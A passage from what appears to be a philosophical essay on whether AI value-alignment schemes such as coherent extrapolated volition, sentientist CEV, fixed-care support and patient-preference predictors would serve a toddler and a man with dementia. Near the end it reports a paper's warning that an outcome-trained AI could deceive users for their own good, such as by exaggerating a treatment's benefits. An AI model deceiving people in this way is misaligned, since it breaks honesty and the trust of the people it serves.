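What happened to these people would also depend on how the AI settled disagreements among everyone else. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning to the Arbital page, crediting Thomas Cederborg, about starting the bargaining from a lottery that gives each person a small chance of becoming dictator. If 1% of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everybody else, the rest might have to give them almost anything to avoid that risk. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the lottery. Such a bad bargain would harm everyone, including the girl, who would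 have had no part in making it.

The main objection to the first proposal adapts an argument about animals. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret asks us to imagine an AI that extrapolates only men's values. After enough thought in ideal conditions, men might give women's interests the same weight as their own. But they might not, and women would then suffer, so we would reject the plan if we could include everyone. We can make the same objection to extrapolating only the values of people who reflect, because they might not give equal weight to the interests of people who don't.

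Moret treats past conduct as evidence, and thinks factory farming should make us less confident that extrapolated humans would treat animals well. A defender could reply that adults love children far more than they love farm animals. Adults do treat children better, but still not very well. *Position* cites UNICEF's estimates that roughly 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly. Better-informed adults might change their minds, but the builders would be relying on that to keep children safe.

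Even if the adults were kind, the girl's reluctance to start nursery would count only if they happened to sympathize with it.

### Extrapolating every sentient being

In 2023, Moret published an alternative called *Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. It would extrapolate the volition of every sentient being that exists, including animals and any digital minds that people create in future. Moret would include any creature with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

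Moret thinks an AI could extrapolate the values of a being that reflects very little. The AI would build a detailed model of the being's mind and give the model more knowledge and better reasoning, leaving the being itself unchanged. Any sentient being at least wants pleasant experiences and wants to avoid unpleasant ones, and many want a good deal more, so the AI always has something to start from. Moret points out that neither a squirrel nor a human can work out its own extrapolated wishes, so the AI has to supply missing abilities in both cases.

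This is the best argument for his proposal, and it applies even more easily to the girl and Walter than to squirrels. If the AI has to supply abilities that everybody lacks, it is hard to see why needing a little more help should disqualify someone.

Moret says little about people who don't reflect. He mentions children and people with severe physical or cognitive disabilities when he argues that if it would be unfair to leave them out for being powerless, it is unfair to leave out animals too. He doesn't discuss infants separately or ask whether a disabled person's present cares would survive the improvements. In general, he welcomes a large distance between what beings want now and what their models would want, because it keeps an AI from imposing outdated values on the future. That is a good reason not to make medieval values permanent, but a poor one for removing a small girl's wish to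 be with her brother.

His paper contains a possible remedy. When he discusses *actual* enhancements of people and animals, he borrows a list of conditions under which the individual would survive them. For example, the changes should be gradual and leave her with her old memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships. If she can't understand and agree to each step, the process must at least not undermine her control over her life. Moret doesn't apply these conditions to the AI's models, but someone could, and a model of the girl that met them would probably still include her love for her brother.

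The best-known worry about including all animals is how many there are. When Moret shared the paper online, one reader pointed out that there are roughly 20 quadrillion ants. If each counted as much as a person, human wishes would have almost no effect on the result. Moret answered that the AI should multiply the strength of a creature's interests by the probability that it has any. The reader replied that once biologists had shown that dust mites, say, feel pain, the probability would no longer reduce their weight. He added that an ant needs about ten million times fewer resources than a human being, so an AI that gave them equal weight would have a reason to replace us with ants.

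Moret could still say that an ant's interests are much weaker than ours, but he would need to explain how an AI could measure this. He thought human extinction unlikely, because the AI would look for an outcome that satisfied as many volitions as possible. He also conceded that the objections had made him less confident in the proposal. In the paper, he claimed only that there are strong reasons for the proposal, which other reasons might outweigh. For example, an AI that tried to care about digital minds might create a great many of them and misjudge their suffering. People who preferred ordinary CEV might also fight the proposal and leave animals worse off than before.

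Another reader argued that we have practical reasons to include other people but not animals, because people can work together with us. Moret replied that some humans, such as children, can't act on any views about AI, so our only reason to include them could be that they matter in themselves. The reader answered that including all human beings still makes practical sense. Including a remote tribe that has never heard of AI puts little burden on the rest of us, while leaving it out would make other weak groups wonder whether they were next. This argument is especially strong for Walter, because almost anyone who lives long enough may develop dementia. It also gives us a reason to include him that doesn't require us to include ants. But people can both matter in themselves and be worth including for practical reasons, and the builders of an AI would be wise to rely on both reasons.

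Ordinary CEV would already include Walter and the girl, since they are human. Moret gives a reason to include them that doesn't depend on reflection. But he leaves open the harder problem of what the AI would do to their wishes once it included them.

### Correcting facts and means but keeping cares fixed

The third proposal addresses that problem by having the AI correct a person's mistaken beliefs and find better ways to get what she is after, without changing what she cares about. Arbital gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You can bring the lemonade without imagining a wiser version of your friend. Keeping cares fixed also isn't the same as giving people whatever pleases them. Arbital says it would be unhelpful to give vegetarians pepperoni pizza on the grounds that they would enjoy the taste most.

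Something like this already happens in *supported decision-making*, where a person who has trouble deciding alone gets help from people she trusts, but the decision remains hers. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent argued in a 2021 paper that it suits people whose abilities change over time, as they do in dementia. In their model, the person and her supporters identify where she needs help, settle what kinds, and make a formal agreement. The paper reviews evidence that having somebody else decide can add to a person's isolation and stigma, and early evidence that support makes people more confident.

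Peterson and his colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their account. A supporter can influence what Walter wants, and an unscrupulous one could talk him into wanting whatever suits the supporter. It is also unclear when a supporter may stop helping with a decision and overrule it.

Sympathetic critics have replied that Walter's own values can fill both gaps. His supporter may try to change what he wants if this serves what he values, for instance by helping him picture the results of a purchase or by steering him from an impossible goal to a realistic one. By "valuing" these critics mean something close to what Jaworska calls caring, because they think it has an emotional core that many people with dementia keep. In the case of the truck, they think the supporter should begin by persuading and coaxing, but should overrule Walter if buying it really would endanger the grandchildren's security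 and nothing dissuades him.

An AI could follow the same rule. It would keep the savings safe and try to find out why Walter wants a truck. If he misses being on the road, his grandson could take him out for a drive. If he wants something to polish and tinker with, an old truck that no longer runs might please him just as much. The AI would tell the girl that honey makes babies ill, and suggest that she sing to her brother instead. It would also treat her wish to be near him as a reason to delay nursery or to start with mornings only, though her parents might have stronger reasons against this. It wouldn't have to ask what either of them would want if they were cleverer, and neither would need an opinion about their own desires.

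The main difficulty is that we can't always tell whether a person cares about something for itself or only as a means to something else. Suppose Walter drove trucks for forty years, and having a truck matters to him as much as cooking mattered to Mrs Rogoff. Then he has two conflicting cares, rather than a mistaken idea of how to get what he cares about, and somebody has to choose between the two.

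The AI could look for the pattern of emotions that Jaworska describes. If Walter worries whenever he hears that a grandchild is in trouble, month after month, but forgets the truck unless someone mentions it, the grandchildren matter more to him. If both matter a great deal, the AI could hire him a truck for a week every summer, much as Ruth's carers might offer her a soya sausage. Failing that, it could leave the money in the bank, where it can still buy a truck next year. Sometimes none of this will settle the question, and the AI will have to make a judgment that it can't fully justify, as families already do.

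The critics' rule also doesn't help when the thing a person cares about most is what harms her. A woman with dementia might adore her son and care about little else, while he steadily empties her bank account. Stopping him would protect her welfare, but it might not serve anything she cares about. Her supporters should still stop him before she can't pay for heating, but they shouldn't claim to be doing only what she really wants. The third proposal therefore needs a separate limit based on welfare. Within that limit, her love for her son still counts, so he shouldn't have her bank card but should be free to visit her as often as she likes.

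Some people will object that an AI that kept everybody's cares fixed would stop them from growing. This would be absurd for a three-year-old, who will care about many other things by the time she is ten. The AI could instead update her cares as she grew up, and avoid closing off her options in the meantime. This adapts Moret's proposal for dealing with beings who don't exist yet, in which the AI acts at each moment on the wishes of those who exist *then* and adds newcomers as they appear. Adults who can reflect could still ask the AI to disregard a care that they reject, such as the father's concern for his family's honour.

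Updating is less obviously right for Walter. If he stops caring about his grandchildren next year, an AI that followed his current cares would lose *that* reason to protect their money. On Franklin-Hall's view, Walter's old concern for them might still count if he could no longer understand it. The third proposal covers how to treat a person's cares, but not which period of his life they should come from.

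### Predicting wishes from records

The fourth proposal is for the AI to estimate what a person wants from the evidence she has left behind. Such estimates would be useful to doctors now, because when a patient can't decide for herself, they often ask relatives what she would have chosen, and relatives are frequently wrong. In a 2006 review of studies that used mostly hypothetical cases, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time.

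Bioethicists first suggested predicting a patient's choice from what people of similar age and background tend to want. Critics objected that data about other people may have nothing to do with the patient's own values or reasons. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the *personalized patient preference predictor*, a language model trained on material from the patient herself, such as her earlier treatment decisions or things she has written. At best, it could find patterns in decades of her letters that a worried, tired relative would miss. This method also wouldn't require first imagining a wiser version of the patient.

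But these records mostly come from the earlier self. Walter wrote nearly all his emails before he became ill. A model trained on them might correctly predict that at sixty he would never have touched his grandchildren's money, but not that he now spends his mornings looking for the care-home cat. Earp and colleagues partly intend this, because they want to help relatives choose as the patient would have chosen if he could still decide. Anyone who thinks Walter's present cares also matter will need other evidence.

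The problem is worse for the girl, who has written nothing and made no medical decisions. The predictor would have to rely on what her parents say about her and what other three-year-olds are like. It might then predict that she would soon settle in at nursery, because most children do, and miss how much she minds leaving her brother.

Relying on old records also fits awkwardly with CEV. Arbital leaves dead people, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, out of the extrapolation because the living can choose to honour their wishes. An AI that gave weight to what Walter wanted at sixty would give a past self an influence that it denies to people who have died. A defender could answer that Walter is alive and his earlier wishes are still his, whereas Szilard's no longer belong to anyone. That answer assumes that Walter's earlier wishes still represent him, which is what the philosophers disagree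 about.

Tests on healthy people also give reason for some caution. In 2025 Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared members of an American survey panel with "digital twins", language models given detailed information about each person. Over 19 studies, the twins matched about 75% of people's answers, but models given only basic facts such as age and sex did about as well. The detailed information did help the twins capture how individuals differed, though the correlation with people's real answers was still only about 0.2. This shows that a high score can come mostly from information about how people in general answer. These were survey questions, so the results don't show how well a model would predict medical choices.

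The researchers could check the twins' answers by asking the people concerned, but nobody can ask Walter what he would say if he were well. Predictions about his *present* self are easier to check, which suggests a way to improve the proposal. The AI could learn from his carers' notes how he has reacted to news of his grandchildren and whom he looks for at lunch, and then predict how he will react next month. Such a record could be very useful because researchers know so little about what people with moderate dementia still care about. But it would also mean closely watching a man who may not be able to consent, and the AI might mistake apathy for indifference.

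Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle what to do. An AI might know for certain that Walter will ask for a truck again tomorrow and still not know whether to buy him one. A predictor is therefore more useful as a source of evidence for the third proposal than as an alternative to it.

### Newer proposals that give up on extrapolation

Some recent work on alignment moves away from CEV altogether. *Position* proposes minimum standards for AI, including competence and honesty. It warns that an AI trained only to produce good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own benefit, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. Under the paper's standards, an AI could choose what to emphasize and when to bring it up, but it couldn't say anything false. This would be a good limit on the third proposal too, because it would stop an AI from telling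 Walter that the dealer has run out of trucks, as a tired relative might.

But the main text of *Position* doesn't discuss people who can't reflect, and its idea of competence fits them badly. *Position* says the user's goal determines what counts as success, so if Walter's goal is to buy a truck, a competent and honest assistant might get him an excellent price.

*Positive Alignment* would have AI help people flourish in ways they choose for themselves. It suggests that an AI's memory could put a user's long-term projects and "reflective values" ahead of impulsive requests. It also suggests treating a shift from impulsive, first-order desires to reflective, second-order ones as an early sign of flourishing. Walter is losing the ability to form second-order desires whatever the AI does, so by this measure he would seem to be getting worse even during a happy month with his family. Another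 of its measures is whether the AI helps a user build the skills to do a task alone later. That suits the girl, who is learning to put on her own shoes, but it would be cruel to judge Walter by it.

Some of the paper's other measures don't require reflection, such as whether people feel capable and close to others. Walter might feel both while he and his grandson wash a truck. The paper also recognizes that children need different things from adults. But it divides wishes into reflective values and impulsive requests, and Walter's love for his grandchildren doesn't clearly fit either category, because he no longer reflects on it but has felt it since they were born.
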